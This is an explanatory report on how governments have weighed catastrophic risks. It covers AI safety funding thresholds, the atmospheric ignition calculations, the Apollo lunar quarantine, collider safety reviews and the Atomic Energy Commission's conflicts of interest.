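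All these calculations need a probability, and there is no good way to measure one. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths that its new rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, because it considered its earlier figures too uncertain. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, told Newsday that using a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented".

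The evidence on deaths from air pollution is far better than the evidence on AI. If uncertainty is a reason to leave lives saved by cleaner air out of a cost-benefit analysis, the same rule would exclude every estimate of catastrophic risk. But leaving out a benefit has the same effect on the total as setting it to zero, and zero is one of the few values that the evidence doesn't support.

Officials can instead calculate how large a programme's effect would have to be to justify its cost, then ask whether anyone has a good reason to think the actual effect is smaller. For CAISI, the required effect is 6 in a billion, so most people who think its tests help at all would consider it worth funding. For a plan to spend 8% of GDP, the required effect is so large that the uncertainty matters, and a government should want much better evidence first.

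Better estimates of the damage would also help. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would work better for a cyberattack on the power grid than for human extinction, because insurance has no use if no one survives to make a claim.

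### Does the money buy safety?

A programme can also increase the risk. Safety research sometimes makes AI more capable, and a weak test can reassure people about a dangerous model. By the same break-even figure, a $27 million programme that raises the risk by 6 in a billion does $27 million worth of harm. When so many lives are at stake, the price of a small programme matters far less than whether it does more good than harm.

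Suppose officials think a testing programme has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, the programme cuts the risk by 2 in 10 million, which is worth about $880 million. If the odds are reversed, it does $880 million of damage on average. Spending an extra million dollars to find out whether the programme cuts or raises the risk could be worth more than giving it a larger budget. For example, officials could check whether earlier test results changed any company's decisions.

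### The price of delay

Slowing AI down also leads to deaths if AI would have prevented them. In a hopeful case, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. Each year of delay then means about 1.7 million more American deaths, and is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than half a percentage point. That is a demanding standard for a general pause, and about 800,000 times the effect that CAISI needs to have.

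Three things make the standard less demanding. First, most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while an extinction would also kill children, so counting years of life instead of lives lowers the threshold. Second, the halved death rate is an assumption, and hospitals would need years to put new treatments into use even if AI discovered them tomorrow. Third, a government could delay only the systems most likely to escape control and still fund narrower models that search for drugs. The harm from delay would then depend on how much of the medical benefit requires the dangerous systems.

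### Small chances of enormous losses

Philosophers call one problem with this way of reasoning "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You don't believe the promise, but if the reward is big enough, even a tiny chance that it is real seems to outweigh the money in your wallet. A lobbyist could do the same to a government by inventing ever larger disasters.

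The ordinary cost-benefit test limits how much a government should spend to reduce a catastrophic risk. At $13 million each, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth about $4.4 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-trillion cut in the risk is worth at most $4,400, whatever the scenario. The limit disappears if officials also count vast numbers of people who might live in the distant future. Shulman and Thornley think the argument for counting them "overshoots", because it would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for minuscule cuts in risk, which voters would not accept. They want governments to fund what passes the ordinary test, plus anything more that citizens are willing to pay for to benefit future generations.

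Even with the limit, a threshold of 6 in a billion is so low that thousands of projects could claim to meet it, and nobody could prove them wrong. A government with a fixed budget should therefore ask which project would reduce the risk most per dollar, and require each applicant to explain how their project would reduce it. That would favour a team that can show a flaw in an existing safeguard over one that only describes a terrible outcome.

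The objection to acting on tiny probabilities is much weaker against the risk itself than against claims about single projects, because a 1% or 5% chance isn't tiny by the standards of public policy. One fire inspection is also very unlikely to save a life, but cities pay for inspections because fires are common enough that the whole programme saves lives.

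## Have governments checked whether their own research could cause a global catastrophe?

At least three times since 1942, people working for governments have checked whether planned research could kill everyone on Earth. Physicists building the atomic bomb asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere. NASA prepared for the chance that astronauts would bring lethal microbes back from the Moon. Two publicly funded laboratories asked physicists whether a particle collider could destroy the planet. The work went ahead each time and nothing terrible happened, but that is weak evidence that the checks were good, because harmless research would have turned out fine even if the check had been careless.

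### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

At a 1942 meeting of about eight physicists at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons, Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the surrounding air. Hans Bethe, who was there, recalled this in a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015). Air is mostly nitrogen, and if two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can rearrange into carbon and oxygen and release energy. If that energy made neighbouring nuclei react too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

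Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile Bethe worked out how easily two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found that a reaction was "just incredibly unlikely". Teller was soon convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he returned from Chicago.

At Los Alamos, Teller assigned the problem to Emil Konopinski. The two apparently wrote a report in 1943, but the historian Alex Wellerstein has seen only references to it. The version historians can read, LA-602, is by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller and dates from August 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test. Its reasoning probably resembles the earlier reasoning, but historians can't tell from it exactly what the scientists knew when they set off the bomb.

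Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the energy that burning air would produce with the energy it would lose.

1. To estimate production, they made deliberately alarming assumptions. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed that nearly every direct hit causes a reaction. They also assumed that each reaction releases as much energy as possible and that all of it stays in the hot air.
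2. To estimate losses, they followed the energy from the nuclei to the electrons around them. Hot electrons give off radiation, and air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes.
3. They divided losses by production and called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the hot air cools faster than it burns and the reaction dies out.

The factor stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered, but it fell to about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. Only a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres could heat enough air to that temperature. Even then, the escaping radiation would pick up extra energy from the electrons, which would cool the air faster still.

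They were less confident at the end of the report. They allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Later work has supported their conclusion. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that no bomb could ignite the real atmosphere or oceans. An ocean with 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) would burn, but only if a 20-million-megaton bomb set it off.

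### Did Compton accept a three-in-a-million risk?

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton about these discussions. According to Kent (2003) in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan, citing the same interview, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

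Bethe rejected the story altogether and wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, through a colleague, Bethe suggested to Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, that Compton had made up the number. Kent thinks Compton probably did give that number, since he never corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with humanity.

The three-in-a-million figure probably didn't come from a calculation, because LA-602 contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. It's also unclear whether anyone set a threshold before the test. If Compton really was willing to accept a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, that was equivalent to about 7,000 deaths on average, given a world population of about 2.3 billion.

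Compton, or General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole bomb project, could have stopped the work. All the reviewers were helping to build the bomb, and wartime secrecy made it hard to ask anyone else. In early 1946 an outsider, the high-pressure physicist Percy Bridgman, wrote a letter because he worried that a planned underwater test might ignite the sea. He called the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe "exceedingly weak". Los Alamos passed the letter on to Groves. Wellerstein found no clear sign that it changed anything, but suspects that it may have prompted the scientists to write LA-602.

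### The reaction that the experts missed

The scientists were right about the atmosphere, but eight years later weapons designers at Los Alamos seriously underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb. They expected Castle Bravo, which the United States exploded in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, to yield about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of how a calculation can fail even when experts understand the theory.

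The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would turn into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but they treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons also split the lithium-7, producing more tritium and more neutrons. Fallout spread over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The explosion was about 2.5 times as large as expected, an error bigger than the smallest safety factor in LA-602. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the bomb designers were making a best guess, while Konopinski and colleagues deliberately overestimated the danger. But overestimating the danger from known reactions doesn't protect against a reaction that everyone has left out of the calculation.

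### A quarantine for the Moon

In 1960 the Space Science Board of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, warned that lunar samples might contain living organisms, and in 1962 it recommended a quarantine. According to Carter's *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (2001), a history based on records in the US National Archives, NASA paid little attention until Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about the danger at a budget hearing in April 1963. The Public Health Service later warned that it might not let the astronauts back into the country.

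Also in April 1963, President Kennedy sent *National Security Action Memorandum No. 235* (1963) to NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the National Science Foundation and other agencies. It required them to notify the White House of large experiments that might harm the environment, early enough for officials to change or cancel the work. A later version of the rule governed nuclear-powered launches.

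Most scientists thought the Moon was lifeless. In March 1966 George Mueller, the head of NASA's crewed flight office, told Congress that the chance of bringing back something deadly was "one in a hundred million". At a later hearing that year, he put it at one in a billion, "in the best estimate of the biological community". Nobody seems to have explained the tenfold change. With about 3.6 billion people alive at the time of the first landing, the first estimate amounts to 36 deaths on average and the second to about four. Congress appropriated $8.1 million for a Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston.

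The plan was to keep the astronauts, the rocks and anyone exposed to them behind a sealed barrier until 21 days after the crew first touched lunar dust. Technicians would handle the rocks in vacuum chambers, through gloves fixed to the walls, and test them for life. If an organism got loose inside, armed guards would seal the building, and officials might bury the building under dirt and concrete.

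The weakest part of the plan was the journey to the laboratory. The capsule would vent air after landing in the Pacific, and the crew would open the hatch at sea. Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy on the committee overseeing the quarantine, argued that this made the other precautions pointless. NASA's engineers replied that lifting the capsule with the astronauts inside might kill them, and that filters on the vents would make the capsule dangerously hot. The committee gave in, and the plan was for the crew to vacuum up dust on the way home and put on sealed suits with filters before climbing out.

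Apollo 11 landed in the ocean on 24 July 1969. Swimmers opened the hatch, passed suits inside, and later sprayed the crew with disinfectant. When the astronauts took off their suits, there was salt water inside, which suggests the suits leaked.

During a full rehearsal in March 1969, every section of the laboratory had at least one breach. David Sencer, who led the government's disease-control centre and chaired the oversight committee, refused to certify the building and listed 22 actions NASA had to take first. NASA reorganised the laboratory, but nobody tested it with live microbes or inspected it to confirm that staff had made the changes. An official signed the last certificate less than 24 hours before the crew splashed down.

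The environmental historian Dagomar Degroot has since shown from archives that officials expected the lunar quarantine to fail. The New York Times described his paper, *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* (Degroot, 2023), in a report that the Deccan Herald reprinted. Scientists at a 1964 conference agreed that a quarantine was necessary but would probably fail, and that it could at best slow the escape of microbes until someone found a countermeasure. NASA publicly maintained that it could protect the planet. After the crew returned, leaks exposed 24 workers to lunar material by Degroot's count, while Carter mentions only six. Degroot concludes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed", in a passage quoted by IFLScience.

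*Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, gives NASA more credit, stressing that the government took elaborate precautions against a danger that hardly anyone expected. Christopher Kraft, a prominent NASA flight controller, thought the precautions were excessive and called the programme "stupid, disgusting and politically mandatory".

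A leaky quarantine still has some value, depending on the organism. Isolating the crew on the ship and in Houston would have helped against a disease that passes from person to person, but not against a microbe that could live in seawater.

The Public Health Service and other regulators had legal powers that could have delayed the mission, but in August 1967 they agreed not to take any action affecting the lunar programme unless every agency on the committee recommended it. NASA was on the committee, so it could veto any such action. Even Sencer, who had protested against the recovery plan for the first mission, accepted it, apparently because no one wanted to be remembered for keeping Americans off the Moon.

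### Black holes and strange matter

In 1999 the US Department of Energy's Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. A reader asked in a letter published in *Scientific American* whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned another possible danger, from "strangelets", which he also thought implausible. Newspapers took up the story, and Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

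*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, covers three dangers. A black hole might form and swallow the Earth. A collision might tip empty space into a more stable state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Or the collider might make a strangelet, a tiny lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. A dangerous strangelet would turn any atomic nucleus it touched into more strange matter.

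A strangelet disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do damage, those lumps had a negative charge that attracted nuclei, and the collider could make them. Jaffe and colleagues had theoretical reasons to doubt all four conditions.

They also used evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have collided with each other and with stars and planets for billions of years. About 10^47 collisions like RHIC's have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and the collider was due to produce about 2 × 10^11 over ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives a chance of at most about 2 × 10^-36 that RHIC would destroy space itself.

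The argument is less conclusive for strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates keeps moving fast and may break apart before it can do harm. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products can be nearly at rest. A team led by Alvaro de Rujula, of the European laboratory CERN, tried to avoid this problem by studying cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into new stars and blow them up, so astronomers would see more supernovae. But Kent (2000) noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that a strangelet would leave no trace if it decayed on the way. One made in a laboratory might still survive long enough to be dangerous.

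CERN faced the same questions over its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth. Earth's survival was not enough to show that black holes would be safe, because a fast one with no electric charge could pass straight through the planet, while a slow one might stay. The review therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed these stars long ago.

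### How small a risk is small enough?

De Rujula's team put the risk from strangelets at RHIC at less than 2 in 100 million over ten years, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied this bound by the world's population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that the US government would never have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone could not be reassuring. De Rujula told *New Scientist* that this multiplication was "absurd", but governments ordinarily use the same method for smaller hazards.

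Kent found a worse mistake in the first version of the Brookhaven report. Some of its calculations could only rule out risks above about 1 in 10,000, and the reviewers had said that this left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent's criticism, and in the new version declined to say how much risk would be acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had based its approval partly on the first version, and found no sign that Brookhaven had sought approval again.

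These figures are upper limits, and the real risk may well be zero. Johnson likewise stresses in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that the flaws in the safety reports don't mean the collider was likely to destroy the Earth. The reviewers' main argument was always the theoretical one, which Kent did not try to refute. The criticism was that physicists had decided what risk the public should bear without comparing it with any existing standard.

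Kent applied one such standard to a global catastrophe. British rules on nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk of serious harm below one in a million, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. If an accident would kill five, that limit allows an average of 5 deaths per million years. For an accident that would kill 6 billion people, keeping to the same average requires a yearly risk of no more than about 10^-15. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a looser "asteroid test", under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the chance of extinction from a large asteroid, about one in a billion a year.

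The two standards differ by a factor of a million. Kent's is very strict, and it doesn't count the benefits of research, as Kent partly concedes. But the asteroid test would, oddly, allow a laboratory to impose a new danger on everyone because a bigger natural one already exists. Governments could have debated these standards before the collider was ready to run, when delay would have cost much less.

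### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues raised a different problem, which applies even if everyone agrees on an acceptable level of risk. An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster really gives the chance of a disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the safety argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of X given A.

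Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion.

1. The report's figure is P(X|A), so P(X|A) is one in a billion.
2. The argument looks very solid, so the chance that it has a serious flaw is only one in a thousand. P(not A) is then 0.001 and P(A) is 0.999.
3. Even if the argument is flawed, a catastrophe remains unlikely. Suppose P(X|not A) is also one in a thousand.
4. The first half of the formula gives just under one in a billion. The second half gives 0.001 × 0.001, which is one in a million.
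5. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake, so a lower estimate from the same argument hardly changes the overall risk. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC's safety reviewers, once spoke of odds below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster. If that figure replaces one in a billion in the example above, the overall risk is still about one in a million.

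A reasonable guess for the chance of a serious flaw is one in a thousand, though that may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. De Rujula's team needed about 30 steps to reach its limit on the risk from RHIC. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one.

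The safety argument for RHIC had a gap. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The Earth's survival would therefore look the same to us whether disasters were rare or we had been extremely lucky. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form, because if disasters were frequent, it would be surprising to live on a planet that formed as late as ours. They concluded that the yearly risk from colliders was below one in a trillion, which supported the reviewers' conclusion that RHIC was safe.

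The hardest number to defend is P(X|not A), the chance of a catastrophe if the argument fails. A flawed argument often has a true conclusion. If Konopinski had made an arithmetic error, his conclusion that nitrogen would not ignite could still have been true. Changing P(X|not A) from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total risk in the example from one in a million to about two in a billion.

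Ord and colleagues think that anyone who relies on such a low value of P(X|not A), the chance of a catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, should have to justify it. For the LHC, they imagined a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety report was flawed. P(X|not A) would then have to be below 0.15%, which they thought too bold to assume without further argument. In some cases, it may not be so hard to justify. If the four conditions for a dangerous strangelet are independent and each has a one-in-six chance, the chance of all four is about 0.08%. But an error in the underlying physics could make several of them more likely at once.

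Adding a second, independent argument reduces the risk from error much more than making the first argument more precise. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, the risk from error then falls from one in a million to one in a billion. Ord and colleagues praise the black-hole research behind the LHC report for using several independent arguments. Even if black holes don't evaporate as theory predicts, separate arguments for safety rely on their electric charge and on the survival of dense stars.

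### How independent were the reviewers?

| | Who raised the concern? | Who checked? | Who could have stopped the work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atmospheric ignition | Teller, a bomb physicist | Other bomb physicists, including Teller | Compton, Groves and their superiors |
| Apollo quarantine | Academy scientists; later, health officials | A committee of regulators, Academy scientists and NASA | NASA; after 1967, the committee only with NASA's consent |
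| RHIC | A magazine reader and the press | Four physicists chosen by the laboratory's director | The laboratory and the US government |
| LHC | Outside critics | Five physicists, four of them from CERN | CERN and its member states |

The collider reviewers were close to the projects they judged. Wit Busza, one of the four Brookhaven reviewers, led an experiment at RHIC. Mangano co-wrote both the LHC safety review and the black-hole research it relied on. In 2008 opponents of the LHC asked a US court to intervene, but the judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction.

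In their defence, few people outside the field could have followed the calculations, and the reviewers would have died with everyone else if they had been wrong. The danger to themselves gave them a good reason to avoid a disaster they foresaw, but it did not stop them from believing too easily that an experiment they wanted was safe. Busza and colleagues' "comfortable margin" looks like that kind of mistake, and it took an outside physicist to notice it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

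Apollo had the most independent reviewers. They found the main faults before launch and explained them clearly, but they had given up the power to delay the mission, and the capsule still opened in the Pacific. Kent's proposals would help with both problems. Experts with no stake in an experiment would study it well in advance, and governments would agree beforehand on how much risk to accept. Ord and colleagues also propose a "red team" that would look for ways the experiment could cause a disaster and exchange criticisms with the scientists making the ordinary assessment. The red team would make a difference only if someone were willing to postpone the experiment when the team found such a risk.

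## What happened when one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear technology?

From 1954 to January 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Its officials wrote many strict rules, but several times they kept doubts about reactors from Congress and the public to avoid slowing the industry down. In 1974, Congress voted to split the agency. People still argue over whether the split made reactors safer or mostly made them more expensive. Since 2025, the White House has pushed the regulator partway back towards promotion.

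### Haste and spare capacity at Hanford

The AEC inherited its first large reactors from the wartime bomb project, which used them to make plutonium at Hanford, a remote site in Washington state. Army engineers and the DuPont company built the first, B Reactor, in 11 months, according to Gerber (1995). The designers aimed for 250 million watts, more than a million times the output of the experimental reactor in Chicago that had produced the first chain reaction. Their pilot plant in Tennessee used air for cooling, but B Reactor would use water. They had no time to build another pilot plant, according to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor*.

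The planners still left wide safety margins. According to the Nuclear Museum, they looked for about 225 square miles of land, with nothing within four miles of the chemical plants that would extract the plutonium and every town several miles farther away. They put the reactors about 25 miles from Richland, where the workers lived.

DuPont's engineers also built spare capacity into B Reactor. Physicists had calculated that it needed about 1,500 tubes of uranium fuel, but the engineers distrusted the untried design and insisted on 2,004. When operators started the reactor in September 1944, its power rose and then faded within about a day. The chain reaction was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons, and nobody had known how strongly. Fuel in the extra tubes overcame the effect. Without them, the project would probably have lost months.

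The builders took less care over chimney emissions. Extracting plutonium from used fuel releases iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. Half of it decays every eight days, so storing the fuel for a few months would have removed nearly all of it, but the bomb makers were in a hurry. In its early years Hanford released roughly 700,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, and the government kept this secret for decades. A much later federal study found no more thyroid disease among local people with higher estimated doses than among those with lower ones, but nobody could have known this in 1945.

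### One commission, two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. A new Act in 1954 let private companies own reactors and required the AEC to continue making weapons, encourage commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the regulator's official history, traces the urgency of commercial development mostly to the Cold War. The United States had no pressing need for the electricity, but its leaders feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would win what one commissioner called a "nuclear power race". Another commissioner, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

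The conflict between the two jobs became public the following year. A group of utilities wanted to build Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor (one that makes more fuel than it uses), within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor would be safe there. The AEC refused to give the report to Michigan's governor, and offered it to its oversight committee in Congress only if the committee kept it confidential. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip that he planned to attend the groundbreaking while his staff were still reviewing the application.

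In August 1956 the commissioners voted three to one for a "conditional" construction permit, which left the safety questions for later. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily do this, but feared that waiting might delay an important programme. Walker and Wellock think officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build reactors.

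Two of Fermi 1's 103 fuel assemblies melted in an accident in 1966, but no radiation escaped, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history from a group that promotes energy innovation. The advisers were right that the design was not well enough understood, although its layers of protection held that time, as the AEC had said they would.

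### The worst case and who would pay for it

While Fermi 1 was still in the news, Congress, which was considering an insurance law, asked how bad a reactor accident could be. The AEC gave the question to Brookhaven, the national laboratory that later reviewed the dangers of its own collider. Its 1957 report, WASH-740, described a reactor 30 miles upwind of a large city that loses its cooling water and releases much of its radioactive material into the air. In the worst case, the accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage.

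The AEC relied on a poll of experts to estimate the probability of a major accident, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Their guesses ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. With a hundred reactors, that range implies anywhere from an average of 3.4 deaths a year to about one death every 3,000 years. Policy depended far more on the experts' guesses than on the careful work on wind and fallout.

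Companies took the danger seriously enough to refuse liability for a major accident. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor, more than they offered any other industry. A General Electric executive told Congress that without government cover his company would stop work on a plant it was already building. The Price-Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of public money and capped liability at the total, $560 million. The cap was 8% of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case. Senator Clinton Anderson had picked the $500 million fairly arbitrarily, to avoid an unlimited commitment of public money to industry. Congress could vote more after an accident.

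The anti-nuclear group WISE objects that the AEC used a frightening study to win protection for the industry when it should have been cautious. That is largely fair, since a company that will not pay for most of a disaster has less reason to prevent one. But Anderson also used the bill to force reforms on the AEC. The bill gave the safety committee a basis in law, made the committee's reports on licence applications public, and required a public hearing for every application. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them to get the insurance.

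In 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven to repeat the calculation, as reactors had become much larger. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the 1965 draft's worst case as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage. The AEC told Congress in general terms that a worst case could now be more serious, but withheld the draft until 1973, when critics threatened to sue for it.

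Officials had some excuse for not publishing Brookhaven's draft. It gave no probability of an accident, and they had seen the reaction to the first report, which Time magazine thought had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument. But the draft was almost the only official estimate of the damage a large modern reactor could do to a city, and the AEC was approving dozens of such reactors while the draft remained unpublished.

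### Would the emergency cooling work?

In 1966 and 1967, utilities ordered 51 reactors. Designers increased plant capacity from 500 megawatts to 800 and then 1,000, although nobody had run a plant much above 200. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection workload grew sixfold, while its regulatory staff grew by half.

The safety committee noticed that losing cooling water was more dangerous in a large reactor than in a small one. A reactor's radioactive fuel goes on producing heat after shutdown, so it might melt if a pipe broke and the cooling water escaped. Engineers were confident that the thick containment building around a small reactor would hold if this happened. In a large reactor, molten fuel might burn through the floor, which people called the "China syndrome", or cause an explosion that broke the building open. A task force confirmed in 1967 that containment could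 fail. Public safety then depended on emergency cooling, a set of pumps and pipes that had to flood the reactor before the fuel melted.

Hardly anyone had tested the emergency cooling system. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was planning a reactor in Idaho to test it, but kept moving money from that project to the breeder reactor, which AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg called a "priority national goal". In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tried a small model with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor. They let the water out through a break and injected the emergency supply. Steam pressure kept the new water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break.

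The model differed from a power plant in many ways, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. The AEC's response did more damage than the result. The agency tried to keep the tests quiet, even from its oversight committee in Congress, and rushed out interim rules in June 1971 that limited how hot reactors could run. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the rules vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts. Public hearings lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages.

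In the large Idaho tests, which began in 1978, emergency cooling worked better than the rules assumed. So the AEC's engineers had probably judged the technology correctly, but the agency had approved large reactors for a decade before anyone could show that.

### A new regulator and a new way to count

By then the AEC was already changing. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, told industry leaders not to expect the agency to fight their battles and described it as a referee. This did not satisfy critics. The final push for a split came partly from people who wanted faster licensing. After the oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on approving plants. President Ford signed the law that split the AEC in October 1974 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025). In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and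 a research agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over promotion.

The new regulator soon published the Reactor Safety Study, which the AEC had commissioned from Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. Such an assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the failure probabilities of the plant's parts.

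1. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of two emergency pumps fails to start one time in 100.
2. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. The chance of a break with no emergency cooling is then one in 10 million a year.
3. Now suppose a single fault, such as a fire in shared cables, disables both pumps one time in 1,000. The chance of an accident rises to about 1.1 in a million a year, eleven times the first answer.

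In March 1975, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation while using a lit candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor.

Rasmussen estimated the chance of a reactor's core melting at about one in 20,000 a year. He expected most meltdowns to harm few people, and he put the probability of an accident on the scale of the old Brookhaven worst case at about one in a billion.

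| Worst case in each study | Deaths | Injuries or illnesses | Property damage | Yearly chance per reactor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WASH-740, 1957 | 3,400 | 43,000 | $7 billion | Experts' guesses: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion |
| Withheld draft, 1965 | 45,000 | 100,000 | $17 billion | None given |
| Rasmussen, 1975 | 3,300, plus later cancers | 45,000 | $14 billion | 1 in a billion |

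The executive summary presented the risk from nuclear power as smaller than the risks from fires, dam failures and air crashes, and supporters quoted it widely. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but thought that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The panel could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

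### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The instruments did not make this clear. Emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut it to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 of the reactor's 66 million curies of iodine-131 escaped. About 144,000 people left the area over five days. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer traceable to the accident.

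The result was better for Rasmussen than it looked. American reactors had by then run for a little over 400 reactor-years, so his estimate implied about a 2% chance that a core would have melted. One melted core at those odds is weak evidence against the estimate, though it hardly supports it either. His team had also found that small leaks and human error posed more danger than the large pipe breaks that dominated licensing, and that most such accidents would do little harm to health. Longstreth and colleagues credit the study with getting both points right. Regulators had done little with the warning in the more than three years they had had it.

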